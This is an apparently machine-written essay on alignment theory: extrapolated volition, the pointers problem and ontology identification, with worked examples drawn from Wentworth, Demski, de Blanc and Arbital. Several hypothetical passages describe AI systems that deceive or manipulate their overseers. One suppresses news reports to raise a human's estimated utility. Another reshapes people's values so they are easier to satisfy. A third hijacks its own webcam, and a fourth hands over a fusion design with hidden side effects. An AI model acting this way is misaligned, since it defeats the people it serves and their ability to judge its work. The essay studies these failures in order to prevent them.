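# Pointing at humans and their preferences inside an AI's learned world model

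## What an AI must find before it can extrapolate anyone's wishes

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that suit the people they affect, have proposed that very capable systems act on these extrapolated wants rather than on people's literal requests. To do that, a system would first have to locate the people in its world model, the internal structure it uses to predict its observations and the effects of its actions, because it has no other access to them. If nothing in that structure corresponds to a person and to what that person wants, the system has nothing to extrapolate from.

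Suppose a woman says she wants to stop smoking but smokes every evening. An AI that goes by her words will hide her cigarettes, while one that goes by her behaviour will order more. Extrapolated volition tries to resolve this conflict by asking what she would choose with better information and more time to reflect. For a machine to answer that question, its designer must first specify, in a form the machine can use, who "she" is and which of the many processes inside her count as wanting.

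### From a request to a volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces its proposal with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

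An AI needs a procedure to get from Fred's decision to his volition, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. The dynamic takes in knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain state or an approximate model of his mind, and whatever else the AI has learned, such as where the diamond is. It produces a construal of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky describes the steps in between only as "something complicated", and he acknowledges that the name doesn't guarantee that the procedure finds what Fred wants, since one could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves.

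The dynamic is supposed to approximate what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own idea of a good person, and had matured for longer in one another's company. It acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives three directions in which to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with, to some degree, more self-control. The last is hard to apply to the smoker because, as Arbital concedes, it raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others, and parts of the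 smoker disagree about the evening cigarette.

Neither text claims to be a design. Yudkowsky warns that his essay describes what he wants, not how to do it, and Arbital regards the target as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI. Arbital also says that a designer has to give a machine a question it can compute, not the word "right". The designer has to replace the word "people" in the same way.

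### What the procedure takes as input

The AI must first find individuals. Yudkowsky has in mind a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to guess what that person would think after absorbing new facts, reflecting for a year, or growing up for another fifty. He allows that if the system were only to provide a limited set of emergency measures, statistics about the whole population might be enough, without anything like individual votes. The system would then not need to find the smoker in particular, but it would still need to find humankind, because an average needs a population to average over.

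The AI must also find minds and distinguish their parts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. The history of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards; if he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. To work this out, an AI would need a model that represents Fred's hatred, belief, decision and excuse separately, rather than one that merely predicts his behaviour. Infants pose a different problem because, as Yudkowsky points out, nothing in a six-month-old's psychology aims at becoming an adult human. A procedure that extrapolated only the infant's present mind might turn it into something its parents would find appalling.

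The AI must also find the person's wants. These are latent variables in its world model, which it infers from observations and never observes directly. If a smoker says she wants to quit but smokes every evening, her words and her behavior are evidence of different wants. A model in which she strongly wants to smoke and habitually says what is polite might predict her behavior about as well as one in which she sincerely wants to quit but has poor self-control. Extrapolating her wishes from these two models would probably give different results.

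The last thing to find is the boundary of the extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose wants the extrapolation starts from. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of humans now alive and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether to extend citizenship to, say, chimpanzees. Arbital defends this boundary against several wider ones. Including all mammals might make a mistake permanent, whereas if caring for mammals is right, extrapolated humans can decide to do so themselves. The boundary leaves out the dead mainly because "everyone alive" is a simple criterion that people with different views might agree on, and because the dead cannot object. The base does include very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI and any cryonics patients whom medicine could revive. A commenter on the page is unconvinced, arguing that one could equally well weight people by their present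 influence or count everybody who ever lived, and that none of these options stands out enough to end the argument.

I think the more basic trouble is that these are all reasons of fairness and politics.

None of them provides a test that a machine could run. A plain reading of "alive" would exclude cryonics patients, whom Arbital wants to include.

### Models with labels and models without

How hard it is to find people and their preferences in a world model depends on where the model came from. Suppose a designer writes one by hand for a clinic, with an entry for each patient that has fields for cigarettes smoked today and whether the patient wants to quit. The designer chose the model's ontology (the kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world), so they can write a goal that refers to the "wants to quit" field by name. The name doesn't guarantee that the field is accurate,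 though. If the clinic fills it in from a tick on a form, the field tracks whether the box was ticked, which may not match what the patient wants.

Training adjusts an enormous number of values in a world model until the system predicts well, but nobody labels the parts that result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the difficulty with a goal about diamond, which can be specified exactly as an arrangement of atoms. If the world model is an arbitrary computer program that reproduces the system's observations, we still need to find where the program represents atoms. They call this the ontology identification problem. Diamond is the easy case, chosen to leave philosophy aside; human goals involve notions such as "flourishing humans", which nobody knows how to specify in terms of atoms. People also frame their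 wants in terms of their own picture of the world, which a machine's picture may not match. This is called the pointers problem.

A pointer is the part of a system's goal that its designers intend to pick out a particular thing in the world. The referent is the thing the pointer actually picks out, which may not be what the designers had in mind.

### Four ways of pointing

A designer can point by description, for example with "a living human being". In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke describes a theory on which names work this way. A speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, and the name refers to the single object that has most of them, suitably weighted. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing. Kripke thought the theory was wrong for most names but right for a few. For example, the London police used "Jack the Ripper" for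 whoever had committed most of a series of murders. Neptune, on the usual account, was named as the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of others, before anyone had seen it. The Neptune case is encouraging because it shows that a description can pick out something known only by inference, as wants are.

Extrapolation can make a description stop fitting the person it identified. "The woman who smokes every evening" may fit exactly one person today, yet it may not fit her once the system imagines her better informed. Kripke's remedy is to separate the property that fixes a reference from the thing referred to. We can identify Aristotle as Alexander's teacher and still talk sensibly about what Aristotle would have done had he never taught, because the name designates the same man in every situation we imagine. Kripke calls such a name a rigid designator. David Lewis, whom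 Kripke criticises, held that your counterparts in other possible worlds are the people there who most resemble you in important respects. On a resemblance test of that sort, a much-altered smoker might be more like her non-smoking sister than like her original self. Yudkowsky's dynamic avoids this problem because it starts with a model of the actual mind and alters that model step by step, but it still has to start with the right mind.

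The second way is by causal link, as in "whatever caused these words". Kripke held that an ordinary name reaches its bearer through a chain of speakers going back to an original naming, so someone can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing that distinguishes him from other physicists. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued for a related view of words such as "water". He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. An earthling and her double there could be in the same psychological state and still mean different liquids by "water". If that is right, inspecting a network will not always settle what its parts refer to. Two copies of one AI, one in contact with the smoker and the other with her identical twin, could be internally identical and still refer to different people.

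Causal pointing is useful because it works even when the designer cannot describe the target. Its weakness is that any message has a chain of causes. The causes of the smoker's typed message include her wish to quit, the movement of her fingers, the keyboard and an advertisement she saw at lunch, and the phrase "whatever caused these words" applies to all of them.

Pointing by position, as in "the people around me", relies on indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where, and when. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) tells of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe that he himself was making one.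 Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in that belief. He might have been wrong to think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, and even if he was right, believing that this philosopher was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was that philosopher.

The same holds for places. Perry imagines two lost campers who accept every sentence of the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are. A world model could likewise map a city and every resident in it without marking the system's own location, and then "the people around me" would pick out nobody. Some philosophers doubt that indexicals are essential in this way, but *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (Perry, 2022) maintains that some are, in Perry's original sense. Either way, an AI with a goal about nearby people needs some way to locate itself on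 the map.

The fourth way has no such pedigree. A researcher finds a part of a network whose activity seems to track the smoker and defines the goal in terms of "whatever this part of the network stands for". This is attractive with a learned model because it uses concepts the model already has, so nobody needs to define a person. But it leaves "stands for" unexplained. Kripke's objection to the suggestion that "Socrates" simply means "the man called Socrates" applies here almost unchanged. He replied that the relation of calling then determines the reference, and the theory has not explained that relation. Similarly, an internal location specifies where to look in the network, but something else, presumably a description or a causal history, has to make that part a representation of the smoker.

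Descriptions and causal chains can be combined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists hybrid causal-descriptive theories of names alongside the purely causal and purely descriptive ones. For example, "the human being whose decision produced this message" uses a description to pick out one link in a causal chain. This seems more promising than either method alone.

### Having a concept, using it and keeping it

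Three questions about the smoker and any AI meant to serve her are easy to confuse. One is whether the AI has a concept of her at all. If she and her sister share an account, a model may predict the household's purchases very well by representing a single composite customer, without representing either woman.

Evidence that a network represents people doesn't show that any of its goals depend on that representation. An AI might have a rich and accurate model of the smoker, including her wish to quit, and a goal that refers only to the number of cigarettes she records in an app. It would then use that model to bring the number down, perhaps by making the app tiresome to open. Perry in the supermarket is a human parallel, because his true belief about the man he was looking for didn't lead him to look in his own cart.

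Finally, the concept may not keep its referent. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, notes that a causal theory has to explain how a name can change its reference even though the original naming is a fixed historical fact. He answers that the reference also depends on later encounters with the bearer, in which users ground the name again. Suppose the smoker gives her phone to a niece, who keeps using the same account. The system formed its concept from the aunt, but each new observation comes from the niece, and after a year it is hard to say whose wishes the concept concerns. The concept can also lose its referent without any change in the people, if the system undergoes an ontology shift and comes to describe the world in different basic kinds of things. In Soares and Fallenstein's diamond example, finding atoms in a program that models quantum physics is a very different task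 from finding them in a program that models atoms.

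## Why wants cannot simply be copied into another mind's model

The woman who smokes every evening might say that she wants more willpower. She thinks of willpower as a quantity that runs low after work, and she uses it to explain why she lights a cigarette she had sworn off at breakfast. An AI that predicts her well may have variables for her nicotine level, her tiredness, the ashtray on the table and the habit they trigger, but none for willpower, so "more willpower" can't be copied into its model. The AI could raise whatever quantity best predicts her talk of willpower, but that might be her mood, which is not what she meant.

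### The problem stated exactly

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes an idealized person who has a causal model of the world and a utility function. The model is a network of variables X in which arrows run from causes to effects. The utility function u gives a number to each complete setting of those variables. The person chooses the action a with the highest E[u(X) | do(a)], the average utility her model predicts if she does a. Most of the variables are latent, meaning she does not observe them directly. Her eyes receive only light, but her model contains trees, cars and other people's moods, and her utility depends mainly on such things.

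The AI has a different and better model, with variables Y. The pointers problem is to work out which functions of Y, if any, correspond to the latents among X. For Wentworth, this includes working out what "correspond" means and how to turn the answer into an objective for a machine. The designer would like a function f that translates states of the AI's variables into states of hers. The AI could then maximize E[u(f(Y)) | do(a)], which combines her utility with its own predictions. But the AI could know u exactly and still lack f. Wentworth compares an AI without f to a program meant to imitate a text-search tool without access to text.

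Real people aren't expected-utility maximizers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the picture of human values behind the idea that an AI is aligned with one person when it maximizes the satisfaction of her preferences. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought the real case might even be easier, because if people have no unique set of true values, an AI can only satisfy the values that some reasonable model ascribes to them and needn't find a single correct set. Wentworth replied that a looser ordering of outcomes, with gaps where a person has no preference, would still be an ordering of things in her model of the world. That seems right. The idealization removes bias and inconsistency, but what a person wants still has to be translated from her model into the AI's.

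### A killing that never reaches the news

Suppose the woman cares whether a killing happens in a town she will never visit. Her utility is −100 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. She learns about the town only from the news. She puts the probability of a killing at 0.9 if the news reports one and at 0.01 if it doesn't, so she estimates her utility at −90 in the first case and −1 in the second.

| What happens | Her estimate | True value |
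|---|---|---|
| Killing, reported | −90 | −100 |
| Killing, not reported | −1 | −100 |
| No killing, false report | −90 | 0 |
| No killing, no report | −1 | 0 |

An AI that maximizes her estimate prefers an unreported killing to a reported one by 89 points, although the town is no better off. It is indifferent between an unreported killing and no killing, and it would choose an unreported killing over a false report.

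Her estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such towns are in the news for a killing. At her probabilities, 90 of the reports are true and 9 of the 900 towns not in the news hide a killing, which makes 99 killings with a true value of −9,900. Her estimates add up to the same figure, with −9,000 for the towns in the news and −900 for the others. If an AI then gets every report withdrawn without her knowledge, her estimates rise to a total of −1,000, even though the 99 killings have still happened. Her probability of 0.01 for towns not in the news was accurate when the press operated normally, but the AI's interference made it wrong.

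In Wentworth's version, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. It doesn't yet know that mass graves matter, so it doesn't draw attention to them. The person ranks a world low when a picture happens to include a news broadcast about graves, and the AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to go unreported.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a similar problem with a harmless task, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp a ball. The people judging it from video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

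They propose modeling what the judge believes. They write the true value of a course of events as a sum over its features, multiplying how much the judge likes each feature by the degree to which it is present. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the degree to which she *believes* each feature is present. The example has one feature, the killing. When she reads a report of it, she believes in it to degree 0.9 and gives feedback of −90. An AI that knows both numbers can divide −90 by 0.9 to get −100, and assign that full value to a killing that nobody reports.

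With many features, the calculation works if the lists of numbers that represent her beliefs about everything she might observe can be combined to give every mixture of features that can really occur. If she never suspected a killing, whatever she saw, her feedback would not reflect the −100 at all.

This does address the hidden killing, but it assumes a known map, f, between events and the features she cares about. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features, and they suggest using a substitute model whose features translate into hers by a linear formula. Correcting for her ignorance is therefore fairly tractable once that translation exists, but finding it is harder.

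### The true values of things that may not exist

An agent can care about a quantity she will never learn. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to etch your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. If somebody removed your name just before launch, you might never find out, but you would still have lost what you paid for. Similarly, people hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily. The agent takes an expectation over utility because she doesn't know the utility itself, and the mathematics doesn't require that she ever learn it.

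Her utility seems to take as input the actual state of the things in her model, such as people, towns and killings. If it took her estimates instead, she would have no objection to the withdrawn reports. A complete physical description of the world doesn't seem right either, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. But a thing in her model has an actual state only if something in the world corresponds to it. For this reason Wentworth calls talk of her values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data.

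Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers problem", traces the puzzle to two roles that latent variables play. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, considers five quantities that all vary together. A model can link every pair, which takes ten links, or it can add a sixth, hidden quantity and link each of the five to that. The second model is simpler and may predict just as well, but it also commits its user to an additional fact about the world, which could in principle vary on its own. His example is depression, which people speak of as one hidden condition, although many psychologists believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Someone who adopted the hidden variable for convenience may then come to care about its value.

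The extreme case is a man who values the happiness of ghosts when there are none. A commenter on Wentworth's post thought an AI should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real, relying if necessary on the man's own beliefs about how ghosts work. Demski considers a simpler answer, that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy. Either answer may be good enough for an isolated wish.

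Demski therefore considers a case in which more of a person's values depend on a belief. A woman tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors in everything she does, and she explains honesty, diligence and not murdering her relatives by what the ancestors want. If she learns that there are no ghosts, she might keep all of these values and drop only the explanation. She might instead drop everything the ghosts had justified, leaving only physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might go through her values and ask which she would have held anyway and which the ghost belief had distorted.

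Her present psychology may well determine which of these she would do, but Demski argues that she wouldn't trust that reaction. She would want to think carefully, with help, before anyone treated it as her considered view. One could object that most people's attachment to their families never depended on a theory about ghosts and would survive the news. That is plausible, but duties that exist only because of the belief, such as offerings at a grave, are less likely to survive.

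People she will never meet pose a different problem, because they do exist. To explain how she can value them, Wentworth compares her model to a program that generates parts of the world only when a question calls for them. If her utility is a sum with one term for each person, and her decision affects only one of them, she can compare her options by that term alone. She never computes the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, although her utility depends on it. An AI with a better model might represent the stranger in detail, so the translation f could exist for a variable she has never evaluated. But she has no estimate for the AI to copy, and since her choices never affect the stranger, her behaviour doesn't reveal how much she cares.

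### Ranking actions instead of outcomes

If judging pictures of outcomes leads to hidden killings, the AI could instead describe its possible actions and let her rank those. She would then be judging what the AI does, and there would be no pictures to select. Wentworth grants that this would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power who knew exactly where each of the AI's actions fitted into her model, but humans fall far short of that.

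Suppose the AI asks her which of two firms should guard the town. She knows nothing against either, so her model gives each a 0.01 probability of killing somebody, and she ranks them equal at −1. The AI has better information and gives one of them a 0.6 probability of killing somebody, which is worth −60 by her own utilities. Her ranking is based on expected utilities under her model, so it can't reflect a danger that her model omits.

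Some actions have no place in a person's model of the world. Wentworth's example is asking people who lived before modern science about genetic engineering. Their models contain no variable for genes, so they couldn't calculate the expected utility of editing one, even with more time. An AI could teach them some genetics first, but then the AI chooses the lesson, and different lessons might lead to different rankings of the options.

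If the AI plans with her model, it makes her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, her utility function may refer to nothing. Wentworth adds that it is hard to call her model accurate or inaccurate here. We usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts observations, and it is unclear what accuracy means for a latent variable that may match nothing.

A capable AI could understand English and still have this problem. A commenter on the post argued that such a system would know what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximize how often he presses a button. He promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what he means and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the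 button.

A third participant said "understanding" could mean either that the AI's concepts refer to the same things in the world as ours do, or that the AI predicts very well how we will behave when we use the words. Predicting well is evidence of shared concepts but doesn't guarantee them. Even a shared concept isn't enough in the case of ghosts, because an AI could know everything people believe about ghosts and still not know what to do for someone who has lived by those beliefs.

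### Letting people revise their own concepts

Demski accepted Wentworth's statement of the problem but not the kind of solution it seems to call for. In a November 2020 comment, he argued that designers shouldn't impose a method of translation from outside, because a person also has preferences about how her wants are carried into a new model. His example is an AI that has her utility function exactly right but believes the moon is made of blue cheese. If it combines her utility function with its own beliefs, it will make plans she has good reason to distrust.

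Two years earlier, Demski had proposed an alternative in *Policy Alignment* (2018), in which the helper chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the human's own beliefs and utility function. The AI works out what her beliefs imply instead of relying on the answer she gives on the spot. This distinguishes the proposal from the ranking of actions, whose failures it appears at first to share. Her beliefs include views about what to conclude from new evidence, so if she trusts a certain forecasting method more than herself, the AI can run that method for her. In the example of the guards, it could use everything it has learned about the two firms, as long as she would accept that evidence as a reason.

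A reader of *Policy Alignment* objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the human it serves doesn't know that it knows them and would rather it saved the money. Demski replied that if she believes the AI is unreliable about lotteries, she has no reason to want it to act on its beliefs about them. Following her judgment protects her against an AI that is confidently wrong, but she sometimes loses a prize because she mistrusts an AI that is right.

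An older complaint was that human beliefs are terrible to build into a machine. Demski answered in 2020 that the AI should learn the prior, or starting beliefs, that people would endorse on reflection, rather than extract one from their behaviour or brains. People already have practice at dealing with valued things that turn out not to exist, and the AI should learn how they endorse doing so, which may differ from what they actually do.

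In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy asked how an AI that shares a person's prior could outperform that person. She suggested that the AI could use things it has access to, in particular a programmable computer, to consider hypotheses that the person could not.

*Clarifications/Variations* separates this problem from others that readers had run together with it. In the background is Goodhart's law, here the claim that strong optimization of an approximate measure of value usually ruins it, as it did in the 1,000 towns. Demski then distinguishes five difficulties:

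- People can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone must say what it would mean to evaluate them better. He lists coherent extrapolated volition here, as one proposal among several.
- Designers can't write out human values in full, so they need a small amount of information that sets the AI to learning them.
- Behaviour fits many different sets of values.
- Human values refer to things that the AI's model may lack. This is the mismatch of ontologies, and he takes it to be Wentworth's main subject.
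- An AI that is still uncertain about people's values has an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy. It might persuade the woman that killings in distant towns don't matter.

To address the mismatch of ontologies, he asks what someone should want from an AI that fights depression but has no variable for it. His criterion is that, according to the person's own beliefs, the AI's estimate of depression should be robustly correlated with the truth. It shouldn't merely be correlated with her estimate, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that depression is cured. It also shouldn't fall back on the cruder human model, because that would make it a worse doctor. She can reasonably believe that the AI tracks depression better than she does, as she might believe of a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory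 of depression.

Applied to the killing, this might mean she believes that a killing has happened with probability 0.99 when the AI registers one and 0.001 when it doesn't. She then trusts the AI more than the news, so a killing that it registers is worth −99 to her even if no newspaper mentions it. "Robustly" means that the correlation has to hold when the AI is choosing what happens as well as when it is watching. Her confidence in the news failed when the AI was choosing.

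Wentworth expects that a general method of translation exists, provided that it may return an error when nothing matches, and he agrees that people would still need reflection to handle the errors. Demski wants the AI to fail gracefully in such cases rather than settle for the best of several bad translations. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how often human concepts will turn out to be like "ghost" rather than "tree".

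### Whose revisions count

Demski's reply changes the order of work for extrapolated volition. Where a concept fails, a designer can't translate people's present wants into the AI's ontology first and extrapolate them afterwards, because the translation depends on questions that people would settle by knowing more and thinking longer, such as what becomes of honesty when there are no ancestors to please. Yudkowsky's Fred lacked only a fact about two boxes, whereas the ancestor-worshipper lacks the concepts she needs to restate her values. An extrapolation that includes revisions she would endorse can supply them. It can also use a better concept of depression than any living person has, if people would accept it as a better account of what they had cared about.

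But the reply assumes the AI has already found the people. "Her beliefs", "her reflection" and "her endorsement" are latent variables in our model of her. The AI needs a translation for these before it can learn how she would want anything else translated. It can't ask her how to understand "endorse", because it would already need to know what endorsing is to use her answer.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2021) describes a similar regress in value learning. If designers can't specify what people value, they can have the AI learn it, but then they need a measure of whether it is learning well, and they can't specify that perfectly either. Demski proposes that the system treat no measure as final at any level, and that what it learns at one level inform the others.

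Asking a customer what she endorses could correct an AI's rough idea of what reflection is. If the AI has identified the right woman, it can improve its model of her second thoughts by attending to what she says about them. Asking is less likely to correct a mistake about who she is. An AI that has merged her with her sister into one composite customer will consult the composite, and whatever the composite endorses will seem to confirm that the AI asked the right person. The pointer to people therefore has to start from something other than their endorsement, such as a description or a causal link.

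Even a description of what someone wants may refer to something that doesn't exist. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) describes an 18th-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. To answer him helpfully, someone has to guess what he is really asking about, perhaps whether animals can suffer. A commenter objected that the modern notion of moral status may be as confused as the notion of the soul was. If the altruist had defined the extrapolation base as every being with a soul, an AI with no souls in its world model would have to ask people how to amend the definition, and it would need some other way to decide whom to ask.

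## Keeping a goal attached when the world model changes

Suppose a designer has found the variable in an AI's world model that stands for the smoker's wish to quit, and has written a goal that refers to it. The AI keeps learning, and a month later it predicts her behaviour with a hundred new variables, none of which stands for that wish on its own. The goal still refers to the old variable, which the AI no longer uses.

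In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for a situation in which an agent has changed its ontology and its old goal may have no definite meaning in the new one. Rebinding is attaching the goal to the right things again. Ontology identification is the wider problem of specifying a goal so that it picks out the same things in the world however the AI comes to represent them.

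Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through the diamond example in detail. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even with this exact definition, the designers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks might be made of something else. Arbital calls this problem the unknown substrate. It uses the term "unknown representation" for the difficulty Soares and Fallenstein raised, which is finding diamond inside the AI's model.

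AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, shows why the representation is hard to read. It considers every computer program that might be turning its actions into observations. Its designers know what such a program's output means, because the output has to match the bits coming from AIXI's webcam, but they have no similar way to interpret the program's inner workings. One successful program might simulate a whole universe, find a civilization there and induce its members to predict the webcam. To count diamonds using that program, a utility function would have to decode the inhabitants' thoughts. Telling AIXI to seek pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since it could build a device that takes over the webcam and displays them.

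Arbital predicted that changes in representation would cause trouble long before an AI discovered new physics, because the AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. A realistic system would also think at several levels, reasoning about wings in aerodynamics and atoms in chemistry. Arbital reported no known formal theory of how to reason with such a multi-level map, even with unlimited computing power.

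### An agent that believes only in atoms

In Arbital's example, programmers in about 1900 know about atoms but not about nuclei. They allow their AI to consider only universes of classical atoms, in which each carbon atom is labeled 6 and has a list of the atoms it bonds with. The AI can then measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. It averages this count over the universes it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. It also has a rule for translating light in each simulated universe into webcam data, so that it can compare its hypotheses with what it sees.

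Then the AI sees the results of quantum experiments. A universe of classical atoms could not produce these results directly, but it could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. That is the simplest explanation the programmers have left available to the AI. So in this scenario the AI tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, because the diamonds in its apparent surroundings are simulated and don't count, though Arbital does not claim to know what the AI would actually do.

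Adding quantum universes to the AI's hypotheses wouldn't help if the goal stayed the same. Suppose the AI gives them a probability of 0.999 but finds no basic carbon atoms in them. It then counts zero diamond there whatever it does, so it chooses its actions based only on the hypotheses that share the remaining 0.001. A goal written for beings with souls could fail in the same way. An AI that considered souls very unlikely might act entirely for the sake of the few possible worlds that contained them.

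How much harm a crisis would do depends on what happens to the goal. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's 2011 ranking of the possible outcomes by danger. Armstrong thought an AI that could no longer understand the world at all would pose no danger, though he considered this outcome very unlikely. He rated as most dangerous a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would have difficulty noticing the change. One reader thought the ranking was too hopeful even about the supposedly harmless cases, since parts of an AI could keep acting coherently after its overall goal had stopped making sense.

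Another reader objected that an agent of this design never has a crisis. If its prior and utility function use the same ontology, it can't abandon that ontology. It can only become more confused or find a way to describe new observations in the old terms, and its goal still applies. This is true of the atoms-only AI. But as the same reader added, the goal may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended, which was their problem from the start. The objection also doesn't cover an AI that learns its ontology and can replace it.

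One forum participant suggested letting an agent build any models it needed but deliberately having it assign value only in terms of its original concepts, which the participant thought was roughly what humans do. The agent would need a way to translate each new model back into the original one.

### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc tried to construct such a translation for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

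The agent's utility function U gives a number to each old state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. He also needs a map back from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

He chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model with φ, make the prediction there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be nearly the same as the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. After translation, the two models should also predict similar observations.

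De Blanc measures "nearly the same" with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the two agree. If P gives probability 1 to an outcome and Q gives it 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit when the logarithm has base 2, and if Q gives it 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. If Q gives it no probability at all, the divergence is infinite, so maps that hedge do better than maps that rule out something that happens. De Blanc adds up the divergences of all the columns of each matrix and looks for the maps that minimize this total:

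Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

His printed formula has an extra map around each observation matrix. The version here leaves that map out, which matches his explanation in words and makes the matrix sizes fit.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall it stays where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

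De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and makes small changes that reduce the total. He ran it ten times. The rows of his best φ show how a goal of standing in each old cell translates into values for the new ones:

| Goal in the old corridor | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
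| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over cleanly, as we would expect, but a goal on an inner cell does not. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third old cell, its utilities would have been (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying them by φ gives (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent would then go to the fourth new cell and value the third about half as much.

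In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" described the same cell, but in the new one they describe different cells, and the method favors the cell next to the end. The matrices don't record why the designer chose the third cell, so if the reason was a door there, and the unexpected cell lay between that door and the right end, the agent would walk past the door.

De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is a fair description of the old inner cells, which each return to themselves with probability about 0.85. The new middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. His matrices also show that translation makes predictions less accurate. A step right from the new middle cell always leads to the fourth cell, but a prediction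 made through the old model gives that cell a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end 0.50. This error adds about 1.5 bits to the total.

De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc starting point and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, hill climbing found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The method also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same, and De Blanc leaves time steps of different sizes and continuous quantities to others.

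Another limit, which matters more when the goal concerns people, is that the total counts prediction errors regardless of their importance to the goal. Suppose the old model distinguishes a woman in pain from a woman pretending to be in pain, and the two states lead to almost the same observations and later events. A map that confused them would add very little to the total, even though for an AI meant to help her, this distinction might be the most important one in the model.

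### Redrawing the category of persons

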